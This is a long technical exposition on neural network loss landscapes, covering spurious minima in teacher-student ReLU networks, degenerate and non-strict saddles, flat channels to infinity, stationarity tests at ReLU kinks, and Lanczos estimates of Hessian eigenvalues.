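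With two inputs, a very wide student can have spurious minima only if some of its neurons are copies of others. Zimmermann and colleagues proved that at any critical point where all neurons have nonzero weights, the student neurons point in at most 2k different directions. A student with more than 2k neurons must therefore have some parallel ones, and merging them turns any spurious minimum into a spurious minimum of a student with at most 2k neurons. No similar bound is known for more than two inputs.

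The result concerns existence, and Zimmermann and colleagues did not measure how often training ends at these minima.

### A skip connection instead of more neurons

Zimmermann and colleagues also found that adding a linear skip connection removes these minima. The connection is a term b·x that goes straight from input to output, and training adjusts the vector b along with the other weights. It adds d weights, as many as one extra neuron.

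The identity ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z shows what the skip connection does. It splits the ordinary loss into two parts,

L = L_abs + ⅛ ‖Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ‖²,

where L_abs is the loss when every neuron outputs ½|z| instead of ReLU(z). The second part measures the error in the slope. With a skip connection it becomes ½‖b − b*‖², where b* is the value of b that corrects the slope exactly. At any minimum b equals b*, so only L_abs is left. Since |z| is the same for w and −w, a neuron that points the wrong way then costs nothing, and the other neurons have no missing slope to make up. In the three-neuron example, w₃ is only about 5° away from being exactly opposite its teacher neuron, so with a skip connection it would already be nearly right.

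The theorem states that every local minimum has zero loss if four conditions hold:

- The teacher's output weights are positive.
- The teacher's neurons all lie in one plane, though the inputs may have any number of dimensions.
- The student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.
- The student's output weights at the minimum are not negative, which is automatic here because they are fixed at 1.

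The proof assumes that a spurious minimum exists and works out the directions of its neurons, treating w and −w as the same line. At such a minimum, the counterpart of g for L_abs curves downwards at every student neuron, so two student neurons on the same line would create a descent direction. The student neurons must therefore lie on n different lines, with a teacher neuron's line between each neighbouring pair. This requires n ≤ k, so wider students have no spurious minima. For n = k, Zimmermann and colleagues give an explicit direction with negative curvature. They found the calculation behind it through AI-assisted proof search and could not shorten it into a readable argument, so they left the details to a Lean-checked proof.

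For perpendicular teachers, the plane condition limits the theorem to k = 1 and k = 2, so the theorem does not apply to any of the teachers for which Safran and Shamir certified spurious minima. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the plane condition is unnecessary, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious equivalent in higher dimensions.

### Bad minima without bad basins

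A spurious minimum need not have a barrier around it. For example, a student with four neurons can match the three-neuron student at its spurious minimum for the teacher above by splitting w₃ into two copies. We can shrink the first copy to zero and lengthen the second to match without changing the loss. Since g is about −0.015 in the direction of the teacher neuron at 240°, regrowing the first copy in that direction then lowers the loss. The loss never rises along this path out of the minimum, but gradient descent does not follow it because the gradient is zero all along the flat part.

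Finite datasets produce even simpler examples. If all the inputs lie on one side of some hyperplane through the origin, every student neuron can point away from all of them, so that no neuron is active on any input. The neurons stay inactive under small changes in the weights, so the loss is constant nearby and the point is a spurious minimum, however many neurons the student has. Again, a path leads out of the minimum without raising the loss. Shrinking one neuron to zero leaves the loss unchanged, and then growing that neuron in the direction of a teacher neuron that is active on some of the data lowers the loss.

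Such datasets quickly become rare as the number of inputs grows. In two dimensions, N Gaussian inputs all lie on one side of some line through the origin with probability N/2^(N−1), which for 20 inputs is less than 0.00004. But finite data can cause trouble in other ways. Safran and Shamir point out that for an arbitrary finite dataset, even a student with a single neuron can have many spurious minima.

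Because of these examples, results for wide networks on finite data often concern spurious valleys instead of spurious minima. A spurious valley is a region from which every path to a global minimum must go uphill at some point. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, the data-dependent width bounds that Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna proved in 2019 rule out spurious valleys but still allow non-strict spurious minima.

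Their own result for finite data also rules out only some spurious minima. Under the conditions of the skip-connection theorem, it covers minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance r. For any r, if the inputs approximate a Gaussian distribution closely enough, every such minimum fits the training data perfectly. How close the approximation must be depends on r, so a given dataset could still have spurious minima that are lowest only within a smaller distance. Whether those can be ruled out is an open question.

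## What does the test say when the smallest eigenvalue is zero?

The test is inconclusive. The functions x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ both have zero gradient at the origin and Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 there. The origin is the global minimum of x² + y⁴ but a saddle of x² − y⁴, which increases along x and decreases along y. A test that uses only the gradient and the Hessian cannot distinguish the two cases. A critical point whose Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue is called degenerate.

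Checking the function along the zero eigenvector settles these two cases but does not work in general. Peano's function (y − x²)(y − 3x²) also has Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 0 at the origin. The origin is a local minimum along every straight line through it, including the one along the zero eigenvector. But on the parabola y = 2x² the function equals −x⁴, so the origin is a saddle.

### Deciding local minimality is hard in general

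According to *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020), Murty and Kabadi proved in 1987 that it is NP-hard to test whether a given point is a local minimum of a quadratic function on a region with flat sides. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Polynomials of degree four show the difficulty without any constraints. Take a symmetric matrix Q and the polynomial

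p(y) = Σᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ yᵢ² yⱼ².

Let p(y) = xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix and xᵢ = yᵢ². The first, second and third derivatives of p are all zero at the origin. Multiplying y by t multiplies p by t⁴, so the origin is a local minimum exactly when p is never negative. This means xᵀQx ≥ 0 for every vector x without negative entries, and testing a matrix for this property is NP-hard. *Complexity Aspects of Fundamental Questions in Polynomial Optimization* (2020) notes that the problem stays hard even when the entries of Q are small. For polynomials of degree three, *Complexity aspects of local minima and related notions* (2020) gives a test that runs in polynomial time.

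This hardness helps explain why guarantees for gradient descent are weaker than convergence to a local minimum. The noisy gradient descent of Jin and colleagues quickly finds a point with a small gradient and no clearly negative eigenvalue, but that point may be a degenerate saddle.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so the structure of a particular network can still show whether a critical point is a local minimum, as it did for Zimmermann and colleagues' minima with duplicated neurons.

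### Where the zero eigenvalues come from

In the teacher-student setting, a student wider than its teacher has zero eigenvalues at every global minimum where the Hessian exists. At these minima the student's error is zero on every input, so the curvature in a direction u is the average squared rate at which the student's output changes as the weights move along u. The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue when moving along some u leaves the output unchanged, to first order, on almost every input.

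Two student neurons that share a teacher neuron always allow such movements, because they can move by u and −u, like the halves of a split neuron. Each spare neuron therefore adds d zero eigenvalues, for a total of d(n − k).

The global minima themselves form a set with only n − k dimensions, one for each way of moving length between neurons that share a teacher neuron. With six inputs, six teacher neurons and seven student neurons, the Hessian has 42 eigenvalues. Six of them are zero, but the loss stays constant along only one of the six directions. In the other five, the two neurons turn away from each other and the loss rises with the cube of the distance. If the two neurons each have half the teacher neuron's length and each moves sideways by a small distance t, the loss rises to about

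4t³/3π.

For t = 0.1, that is 0.0004. The second-order test is inconclusive at these global minima, and we know they are minima only because their loss is zero.

Training the output weights as well adds more zero eigenvalues. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by any positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so each neuron with nonzero weights contributes a flat direction at any critical point where the Hessian exists. Reordering the neurons adds no flat directions, because it produces separate copies of the critical point.

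Large networks have many more eigenvalues near zero than these symmetries explain. If a network with one output fits N training examples perfectly, its Hessian has rank at most N, so such a network must have zero eigenvalues when it has more weights than examples. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, points out that having more weights than examples cannot be the whole explanation, because many eigenvalues remain near zero when examples far outnumber weights, and even for the population loss.

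Arjevani traces the group to a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem. A small change, such as removing the last layer's biases (constant terms), can expose this version. Its Hessian has a symmetry that may not be visible in the weights, and this symmetry forces many eigenvalues to be exactly zero and others to be equal. In a three-layer network that sorts points from 15 Gaussian clusters, only 29 eigenvalues stay away from zero at one family of symmetric minima. Restoring the original problem breaks the symmetry and spreads the equal eigenvalues into clusters.

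In three-layer networks trained on Gaussian inputs, however, Arjevani found clusters of eigenvalues that are small but positive, so a computed eigenvalue near zero does not prove that a point is degenerate.

### The loss around a global minimum

At exact width, where n = k, none of this happens. Safran and colleagues proved that at every such size, the Hessian's eigenvalues at the global minimum are all at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. They wrote the Hessian as the sum of two matrices, one with smallest eigenvalue ¼ and the other with no eigenvalue below −1/(2π). The eigenvalues change continuously with the weights, so they all stay positive in some region around the minimum. The loss is strongly convex there, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least a fixed amount, and gradient descent with small steps converges to the minimum exponentially fast.

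With at least one extra neuron (n > k) and at least two inputs, however, Safran and colleagues proved that every neighbourhood of a differentiable global minimum contains points where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. One such point arises when two student neurons that share the teacher neuron v₁ both turn by the same small angle. They still act as a single neuron, but it no longer matches v₁. On the boundary where this neuron switches on, its output is zero, while v₁ gives a positive output on half of the boundary. The student's output is too low on that half, so the loss has negative curvature in the direction that moves the two neurons apart, as in the splitting argument. For two equal halves turned by 0.1 radians (about 6°), the curvature is −0.064 per unit length, and it shrinks in proportion to the angle.

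The function x²y² has the same geometry in two dimensions. Its global minimum value is zero, which it takes at every point on the two axes. At (0.1, 0.1) its Hessian has diagonal entries of 0.02 and off-diagonal entries of 0.04, so the eigenvalues are 0.06 and −0.02. The eigenvector for −0.02 points in the direction where x increases and y decreases by the same amount. But (0.1, 0.1) is not a saddle, because the gradient there is (0.002, 0.002), and gradient descent moves from it straight towards the origin. Away from a critical point, a negative eigenvalue shows only that the loss is not convex nearby.

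Many convergence proofs do not need convexity and rely instead on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition,

½‖∇L‖² ≥ λ(L − L*),

where L* is the lowest loss and λ is a positive constant. When it holds, gradient descent with small enough steps shrinks the excess loss by a constant factor per step, even if the minima form a connected set. For x²y², the left side divided by the excess loss is 2(x² + y²). This is about 2 near the point (0, 1) but only 0.04 at (0.1, 0.1), and it falls to zero at the origin, so no single λ works there.

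The network is worse in this respect, because Safran and colleagues proved that the condition fails around every differentiable global minimum once n > k. We can check this by moving the two equal halves sideways by t in opposite directions. The loss is then of order t³ and the squared gradient of order t⁴, so the ratio of squared gradient to loss is about 3t/π, which goes to zero with t. One-point strong convexity, a related property, requires the gradient's pull towards the minimum to grow at least in proportion to the distance. It fails at the same points, even if we ignore movements along the set of minima.

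Such points are rare in the sense that a random displacement almost never leads to one. Suppose that m student neurons share each teacher neuron equally, and move each student neuron a little, perpendicular to its teacher neuron. Let Gᵢ be the sum of the displacements of the neurons that share teacher neuron i, and G the sum of all the displacements. Safran and colleagues proved that the curvature along the displacement is at least

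¼‖G‖² + ¼(1 − 2/π) Σᵢ ‖Gᵢ‖²,

apart from an error term that shrinks faster than the square of the displacement. The bound is zero only if the displacements cancel within every group. For a random displacement of length one, ‖G‖² and Σᵢ‖Gᵢ‖² both average 1, so the bound averages 0.34.

They also proved that gradient descent with added noise converges to a global minimum for functions with this kind of property. That result applies to the network only if the error term is harmless, which they tested numerically but did not prove.

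### What the extra neurons cost in speed

Most directions are good at the start, but gradient descent does not keep the displacement random. Near the minimum, the parts of the displacement that add up within a group shrink exponentially, while the parts that cancel remain. The displacement therefore ends up along the directions where the loss is flattest.

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) shows that extra student neurons slow the learning of a one-neuron teacher. A student with one neuron learns the teacher at an exponential rate. For a student with two or more neurons and small random starting weights, Xu and Du proved that the loss after T steps is at most a constant times 1/T³. They also proved a lower bound of the same order for gradient flow, so the slow rate is not due to a loose upper bound.

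In the proof, the student neurons first turn towards the teacher neuron while they are still short, then grow until their total length is nearly right. The differences between the neurons' sideways components remain. These differences shrink no faster than 1/T, and the loss is at least on the order of their cube.

The two equal halves give the same rate by a short calculation. Since the loss is 4t³/3π, gradient flow reduces t at the rate 2t²/π. After a long time τ (the step size times the number of steps), t is about π/2τ and the loss is about

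π²/6τ³.

The pair needs τ ≈ 11,800 to reach a loss of 10⁻¹², or about 236,000 steps at the step size of 0.05 that Xu and Du used in their experiments. A single neuron that starts at a distance of about one needs roughly 500 steps. At a more ordinary loss of 10⁻⁶, the pair takes only about ten times as long as the single neuron.

Training avoids the slowdown if all the student neurons start out identical, because they then stay identical and behave like a single neuron. A random start makes them identical with probability zero. Xu and Du proved their result only for one teacher neuron. The loss also grows cubically around wider students' global minima when the teacher is larger, so we should expect the same slow final phase when training gets that far.

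### Saddles without a negative eigenvalue

The loss may also fall in a direction whose eigenvalue is zero, in which case the point is a non-strict saddle. Results showing that gradient descent almost never converges to a strict saddle do not cover these points. A one-variable example is w³ at w = 0, where the first and second derivatives are both zero. Gradient descent with small steps from any moderate positive w slowly approaches zero but never passes it, even though the function keeps falling for negative w.

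Non-strict saddles occur in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no activation function in between. Kawaguchi (2016) proved in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* that every local minimum of such a network is global under the squared loss and that every other critical point is a saddle. All of these saddles have a negative Hessian eigenvalue if the network has one hidden layer, but some have none if it has more.

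Networks with a single weight per layer show the difference. If the input and target are both 1, the loss is ½(1 − vw)² with two layers and ½(1 − uvw)² with three.

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | 1 and −1 | 0, 0 and 0 |
| Loss when all weights equal a small t | about ½ − t² | about ½ − t³ |
| Time for all weights to grow from 0.01 to 0.5 | about 4 | about 98 |

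The times are for gradient flow. Starting ten times closer to the origin adds only about 2 to the time with two layers, but it multiplies the time with three layers by about ten. The three-layer loss also has saddles where only u is nonzero. The Hessian there has eigenvalues u, −u and 0, so these saddles are strict, but the negative eigenvalue approaches zero as u does.

*The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, 2021) classifies every critical point of deep linear networks, assuming at least as many examples as inputs, at least as many inputs as outputs, and some mild conditions on the data. At a critical point, the network computes the best linear prediction restricted to some number r of output directions. These directions are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the data, and fitting each one lowers the loss by its eigenvalue.

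If the network has missed a direction with a larger eigenvalue than one it has fitted, the point is a strict saddle. If the network has fitted the r directions with the largest eigenvalues and no layer is wide enough to pass more than r, the point is a global minimum.

In the remaining case, the network has fitted the r best directions but has room for more. To lower the loss at second order, two layers must change together to pass a new direction through the network. This works only if the layers left unchanged can carry more than r directions. Achour and colleagues express this as a condition on the ranks of products of the weight matrices. If every pair of layers is blocked, the saddle is non-strict. Three weight matrices of rank r block every pair, which is why the origin is non-strict with three layers.

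They also trained linear networks of depth five on random data with Adam, starting near either a strict or a non-strict saddle, at a distance of about 10% of the saddle's norm. Runs that started near a strict saddle soon left it, while runs near a non-strict saddle often spent many epochs on a plateau. Someone who stopped training there could mistake the plateau for a global minimum, since the gradient is small and no eigenvalue is clearly negative.

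### A proof that uses no Hessians

Because zero eigenvalues make second-order arguments awkward, Lejay, Lenotre and Toubra (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape of the Linear Neural Network*, proved that linear networks have no spurious minima without computing any Hessian. They assumed only that the columns of the input data matrix are linearly independent. They showed that every critical point is either a global minimum or a saddle from which a path of decreasing loss leads to a global minimum.

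The proof multiplies all the layers into one matrix and builds the path for that matrix. Suppose the network has fitted a direction with eigenvalue λ and missed one with a larger eigenvalue μ. Rotating the fitted direction towards the missed one by an angle φ lowers the loss by ½(μ − λ) sin²φ, which grows steadily until φ reaches 90°. If the network has room for another direction, gradually adding the missed one also lowers the loss. Many sets of layers have the same product, and the proof does not spell out how to follow the path from each of them by changing the layers.

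The argument covers both strict and non-strict saddles because it does not depend on how fast the loss falls near the starting point. For the same reason, it cannot predict how long training stays near a saddle, which Lejay and colleagues list as an open problem. In their experiments with one hidden layer, gradient descent soon came close to the set of matrices that contains all the critical points, and the loss kept falling slowly as training moved along that set. The gradient never reached zero, and no run stopped at a saddle.

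### Flat channels that lead to infinity

In networks with adjustable output weights, training can also nearly stop where there is no critical point. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, studied this in networks with smooth activation functions, starting from the lines of critical points that neuron splitting creates. In small networks without biases, 10% to 30% of random starts ended on a stretch of local minima along such a line. Adding biases removed nearly all of these stretches. But near the lines they found channels, long valleys that run almost parallel to a line and slope downwards very gently without end.

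Along a channel, the input weights of two neurons approach each other while their output weights grow without limit, one positive and the other negative. Let 2δ be the distance between the two input weight vectors and A the difference between the output weights. The product Aδ approaches a constant, so the pair computes the difference between two nearly equal functions divided by the distance between their input weights, which becomes a derivative in the limit. The pair then acts as one ordinary neuron plus a gated linear unit, which is a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that switches it on or off.

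The loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to δ², so the excess is C/A² for some constant C. The slope along the channel is therefore −2C/A³ and the curvature is 6C/A⁴. At A = 100, these are −2 × 10⁻⁶ C and 6 × 10⁻⁸ C. The gradient and curvature are both nearly zero, and the curvature is positive, so the point looks like a flat minimum with finite weights.

Such a point would fail Safran and Shamir's condition 9λ² ≥ 25Bε. In the channel, the smallest eigenvalue λ is at most 6C/A⁴, the gradient bound ε is at least 2C/A³, and the third-derivative bound B is at least 24C/A⁵. The left side is therefore at most 324C²/A⁸ and the right side at least 1,200C²/A⁸, however far along the channel the point lies.

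As the channel gets flatter along its length, its walls get steeper, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows like A². Gradient descent with step size α becomes unstable when that eigenvalue exceeds 2/α, so it gets stuck once δ has shrunk to the order of √α. Gradient-flow solvers avoid this limit, but they move so slowly that Martinelli and colleagues never saw 1/δ exceed a few hundred. To go further, they repeatedly divided δ by a constant and let the other weights readjust. The loss kept falling in proportion to δ², as predicted.

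This is strong numerical evidence that the minimum lies at infinity, but not a general proof. In one worked example with two neurons and one input, two channels end in local minima at infinity, one of which is the global minimum.

Training from ordinary random starts reached channels on every dataset tested, more often when the target function was rougher. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so a channel is not necessarily a bad place for training to end. The limit of a channel can be a function that the network cannot represent with finite weights.

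The main teacher-student example has no such channels because its output weights are all fixed at 1. Large outputs therefore cannot cancel, and the loss grows without limit as any neuron's weight vector gets longer.

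## Can the Hessian be used where a ReLU network is not differentiable?

Whether the Hessian can be used depends on the inputs over which the loss is averaged. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which puts a kink in the network's output. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out these kinks, so the Hessian exists unless a student neuron has zero weights. With a finite dataset, the kinks remain and training often ends very close to one. The Hessians on either side of a kink can't be used to tell whether it is a minimum or a maximum.

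### Why averaging removes the kinks

The gradient for a neuron w is an average that counts only the inputs with w·x > 0. If w turns by a small angle φ, a fraction φ/π of the Gaussian inputs change sides of the boundary w·x = 0, so the gradient changes gradually.

The explicit Hessian formulas use directions p and q that are undefined when two neurons are parallel or opposite. Safran and colleagues proved that the Hessian still exists and is continuous there, because the terms with p and q cancel as the neurons line up. The calculations at split points rely on this result, since the two halves of a split neuron are parallel.

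A step of length t perpendicular to a neuron of length ℓ rotates it by about t/ℓ, so the curvature grows like 1/ℓ as the neuron shrinks. At ℓ = 0, even the gradient does not exist. With one student neuron and one teacher neuron v, the loss at the origin has slope −0.5 towards v, −0.16 perpendicular to v, and 0 directly away from v. If the loss were differentiable there, slopes in opposite directions would be negatives of each other. The origin is a saddle, but a Hessian test cannot detect this because the Hessian does not exist there.

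### Testing a zero neuron by perturbing it

Huang and colleagues met this problem when they added an inactive neuron to spurious minima at exact width. They tested the resulting points by experiment instead. They added Gaussian noise to all the weights, ran gradient descent for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.01, measured how far the network had moved, and repeated this 20 times. They perturbed the weights rather than the overlaps because an arbitrary change to the overlaps may not correspond to any set of weights.

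At exact width the network moved less than 0.001, which they counted as stable. With one or more extra neurons it moved away even when the noise was small. (Their appendix describes the same test with 10,000 steps and the change in loss as the measure.)

A run of 1,000 steps is too short to show that a network returns to a minimum. The smallest Hessian eigenvalue at Safran and Shamir's spurious minima for k = 16 averages about 0.038, and at that curvature 1,000 steps shrink a displacement by only about a third. The test therefore shows only that the network doesn't move away from the minimum.

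The instability in wider networks is more certain, because a neuron with zero weights can always lower the loss at a spurious minimum by growing towards some teacher neuron. At the six-neuron minimum, the slope of the loss averages −0.0084 over the six teacher directions. A new neuron with that slope would grow to a length of about 0.017 within 1,000 steps if the other neurons stayed still, however small it started.

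Huang and colleagues attribute the escape to the negative eigenvalue that splitting creates, but that eigenvalue occurs at points where both halves have nonzero weights. Escape from those points is slower when the noise is small. When the six-neuron minimum is split equally, 1,000 steps multiply a displacement by at most about six.

### Minima on a boundary

With a finite dataset, each example has a boundary for each neuron, the set of weights at which the neuron switches on or off for that example. The loss is smooth between these boundaries and can have a kink on them.

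Consider a single neuron that outputs ReLU(x + b), where only b is trainable, and two examples with inputs 1 and 0. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. At b = 0 the neuron is on for the first example and exactly at the boundary for the second. The table compares two choices of labels.

| | Labels 1.5 and −1 | Labels 0.5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at b = 0 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Slope just below b = 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
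| Slope just above b = 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second derivative below and above | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| The point b = 0 is | a local minimum | a local maximum |

The second derivatives are the same in both columns, and all are positive. The columns differ at the kink, where the slope of the loss jumps by the error on the second example as b rises past zero. This error is +1 with the first labels, so the loss bends upwards there, and −1 with the second, so it bends downwards.

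A stopping rule based on the gradient also fails here. With the first labels, the slope near the minimum is always at least 0.5 in absolute value, so gradient descent with a constant step size jumps back and forth across b = 0.

If b is below −1, the neuron is off for both examples, and the loss is constant nearby. In a larger network, if a neuron is off for every example, its rows and columns of the Hessian are all zeros, which gives one zero eigenvalue for each of its weights. Whether the point is a local minimum then depends only on the other neurons.

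### The curvature that a finite dataset hides

The Hessian can also be misleading at points where it exists. Suppose all output weights are 1, as in the main teacher-student example, but the loss is an average over a finite dataset. Between boundaries, the student's output is linear in its weights, so the squared loss is convex and its Hessian never has a negative eigenvalue, even at a saddle.

More data doesn't make the negative curvature at a split point appear in the finite-data Hessian. For Gaussian inputs, all of that curvature comes from H′, but as the dataset grows, the diagonal blocks of the finite-data Hessian converge to ½I, without H′. At the equal split of the six-neuron minimum, rotating the two halves away from each other has negative curvature in the population loss but exactly zero curvature in the finite-data Hessian.

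The missing curvature is in the kinks. With 10,000 examples, moving each half by 0.001 takes about 16 examples across a boundary, and each crossing changes the slope slightly. Together these changes bend the loss downwards. A step of a millionth usually crosses no boundary at all, and the Hessian describes only steps that small. (If training also adjusts the output weights, the finite-data Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, because the output then contains products of weights.)

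### A test for points on a boundary

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks*, showed how to test boundary points in networks with one hidden layer and trainable output weights. If m pairs of a neuron and an example lie exactly on a boundary, the surroundings can be divided into as many as 2ᵐ regions, each with its own gradient and Hessian. The algorithm avoids checking the regions one by one. It runs three steps, and if one fails, it returns a descent direction and stops.

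1. It checks whether some average of the surrounding gradients is zero. Points that pass are called Clarke stationary. For each neuron, the check is a convex optimisation problem in which every boundary example gets a slope between 0 and 1. In the example above, a slope of 0.5 works for both sets of labels, so the local maximum passes as well.
2. It checks that the loss doesn't fall at first order in any direction. Each region is a cone, and the slope in any direction inside a cone is a combination of the slopes along its edges, with no negative coefficients. There are only 2m different edges in total, so 2m checks are enough. The local maximum fails here.
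3. It checks the curvature in the directions where the slope is zero. If no edge is flat, this is the usual eigenvalue test, restricted to movements that keep every boundary example on its boundary.

Flat edges make the last step harder, because the loss may be flat on one side of a boundary and rise on the other. The test then requires determining whether a quadratic form can be negative when some of its variables must be nonnegative. The hardness of this problem is used to prove that testing for local minima of degree-four polynomials is NP-hard. With p weights and s flat edges, solving each such problem takes time of order p³ + s³2ˢ.

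The algorithm reports a local minimum if the curvature is positive in all the directions it checks. If the curvature is zero in some of them, the algorithm reports only a second-order stationary point, which may still be a saddle.

The amount of computation depends on how many edges are flat. Yun and colleagues trained networks 280 times on random Gaussian data and counted the examples within 10⁻⁵ of a boundary. With 10 inputs, one neuron and 10,000 examples, the average was 9.3, close to the maximum of 10 that their assumptions allow. With 1,000 inputs and ten neurons, it was 1,058, so there could be about 10³¹⁸ regions to check. But no run had more than three flat edges. These counts come from small networks that ended with a loss well above zero. In wider networks, the errors were too close to zero to estimate the number of flat edges.

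For the squared loss, the curvature step is often unnecessary. While no example crosses a boundary, the output depends on each neuron only through the product of its output weight and input weights, and the loss is convex in these products. If every output weight is nonzero, small changes to the weights can produce any small change in the products, so a point where no direction decreases the loss to first order is a local minimum.

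Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2024), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, also cover the remaining cases. They use first-order conditions to define "escape neurons" and prove that a stationary point without escape neurons is a local minimum. If the network has a single output, a stationary point with an escape neuron is never a local minimum.

### Why the same question can be intractable

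The Hessian of a piecewise linear function is zero wherever it exists. Tian and So (2023) proved in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* that it is co-NP-hard to verify that such a function has no descent direction at a given point, so no fast test works in all cases unless P = NP. The same holds for the loss of a shallow convolutional network with ReLUs and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of a group of values.

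The two results are compatible because Yun and colleagues consider only networks without max-pooling and data in general position, meaning that no d + 1 examples lie on the same hyperplane, where d is the input dimension. This makes the examples on any one neuron's boundary linearly independent once we append a 1 to each input for the bias.

Independence matters because it lets the test check each boundary example separately. Suppose that a network without biases has the inputs x and 2x among its examples, with errors of 2 and −1. If a neuron with output weight 1 has both on its boundary, moving it by v changes the loss at first order by

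2 ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(2v·x) = 0.

The upward kink from the first example cancels the downward kink from the second, so looking at the second example alone would wrongly suggest a descent direction.

Tian and So found the exact condition under which the usual rules for combining slopes remain valid in two-layer ReLU networks. For each neuron, the span of the boundary examples with upward kinks and the span of those with downward kinks must share only the zero vector. When this condition holds, stationarity can be tested in polynomial time. Data in general position always satisfy it, but general position is a stricter requirement that ordinary data can violate. For example, if one feature takes only two values, at least half of the examples lie on one hyperplane.

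Tian and So (2025) extended the hardness results in *Testing Approximate Stationarity Concepts for Piecewise Affine Functions*, proving that even checking approximately whether a point is Clarke stationary is NP-hard. For a differentiable function, the corresponding check only requires computing the gradient.

Networks with few weights are easier to test. Ye (2026), in *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses*, showed that listing all the regions takes polynomial time if the number of weights is fixed, with an exponent proportional to that number. Ye also proved that no algorithm can make the exponent grow more slowly, assuming that a similar limit holds for finding cliques (groups of vertices in a graph that are all joined to each other). OpenAI's 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the clique assumption,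 which is weaker.

The proof turns a graph into the loss of a convolutional network with one training example and two weights for each vertex of the clique. If the graph has no clique of the required size, the loss is zero everywhere, so the origin is a minimum. Otherwise, the loss falls in a direction that encodes the clique. This is a worst-case result, and Ye notes that faster tests may be possible for more regular data or particular architectures.

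### Points that are only near a boundary

Training almost never lands exactly on a boundary, and the algorithm of Yun and colleagues applies only to exact points. Tian and So therefore proposed rounding the weights first. Their method finds the nearest weights at which every example that was within a chosen distance δ of a boundary lies exactly on it, while the other examples stay clearly on their own sides. It then runs the exact test at those weights. In the example with labels 1.5 and −1, a run that stopped at b = 0.01 would round to b = 0 and pass the test.

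If the original point is close enough to a stationary one, and the condition on the spans holds at both the stationary and the rounded point, the test detects this up to an error proportional to δ. The right δ is usually unknown, so the method starts with a large value and repeatedly halves it. Their 2025 paper extends the idea to all piecewise affine functions, given a subroutine for the exact test.

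Such a test could tell us when to stop training. A fixed number of steps cannot, because for any number of steps, step size and starting point, there is a piecewise affine function of two variables on which the subgradient method (gradient descent for functions with kinks) has not yet come near a stationary point. But the rounding method checks only first-order conditions, and Yun and colleagues left extending their curvature test to nearby points for future work.

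## How are negative eigenvalues measured in large networks, and what do they show?

Researchers estimate negative eigenvalues by multiplying the Hessian by vectors, without computing the full matrix. The estimates show that the Hessian of a large network usually has some negative eigenvalues, and that these shrink toward zero as the network fits its data better. The estimates rarely settle whether a trained network is at a minimum or a saddle, because training almost never stops at a critical point.

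The full Hessian of a large network is too big to store. A network with p weights has a Hessian with p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries, which is 666 for the six-neuron student with 36 weights. Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, studied an image classifier with about 3.3 million weights. Its Hessian has about 5.4 trillion distinct entries, which would take up roughly 20 terabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of a language model with 70 billion weights would take up about 10 billion terabytes.

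### Multiplying by a matrix nobody has stored

For any vector v, computing the product Hv takes only about as much computation as two gradients. If g is the gradient, then g·v is a single number that depends on the weights, and its gradient is Hv. Automatic differentiation software can therefore compute Hv by differentiating twice.

For very large models it can be easier to compare two gradients at nearby points:

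Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)) / 2ε.

If the step size ε is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors do. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated that the best ε in 32-bit arithmetic is between about 0.001 and 0.01, with a typical error of around 10⁻⁵. In the 16-bit format common in language-model training, the error is around 10⁻².

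They also point out that a difference over a finite step averages the curvature along a short segment instead of measuring it at one point. For ReLU networks on finite data, this average includes some of the curvature in the kinks, which automatic differentiation leaves out, so the two ways of computing Hv can give different results.

### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method estimates eigenvalues of H from a modest number of these products. It starts with a random vector q₁ of length one, computes Hq₁, removes the component along q₁ and rescales the rest to length one to get q₂. Each later step does the same with the newest vector, removing the components along all the vectors so far. After m steps, the numbers qᵢᵀHqⱼ form a small m × m matrix T. The eigenvalues of T, called Ritz values, are easy to compute and serve as the estimates.

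The smallest Ritz value is the lowest curvature over all directions in the span of q₁ to qₘ, so it is never below the smallest eigenvalue of H. A negative Ritz value therefore proves, apart from rounding errors, that H has a negative eigenvalue. If all the Ritz values are positive, H may still have a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector lies mostly outside that span.

The number of Lanczos steps needed to find a negative eigenvalue depends on how far it is from the others. Suppose a network has 100 million weights, and all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 except for one at −0.001. For a typical starting vector, a standard error bound guarantees a negative Ritz value after about 210 steps. If the negative eigenvalue is −0.000001 instead, the bound guarantees one after about 8,400 steps.

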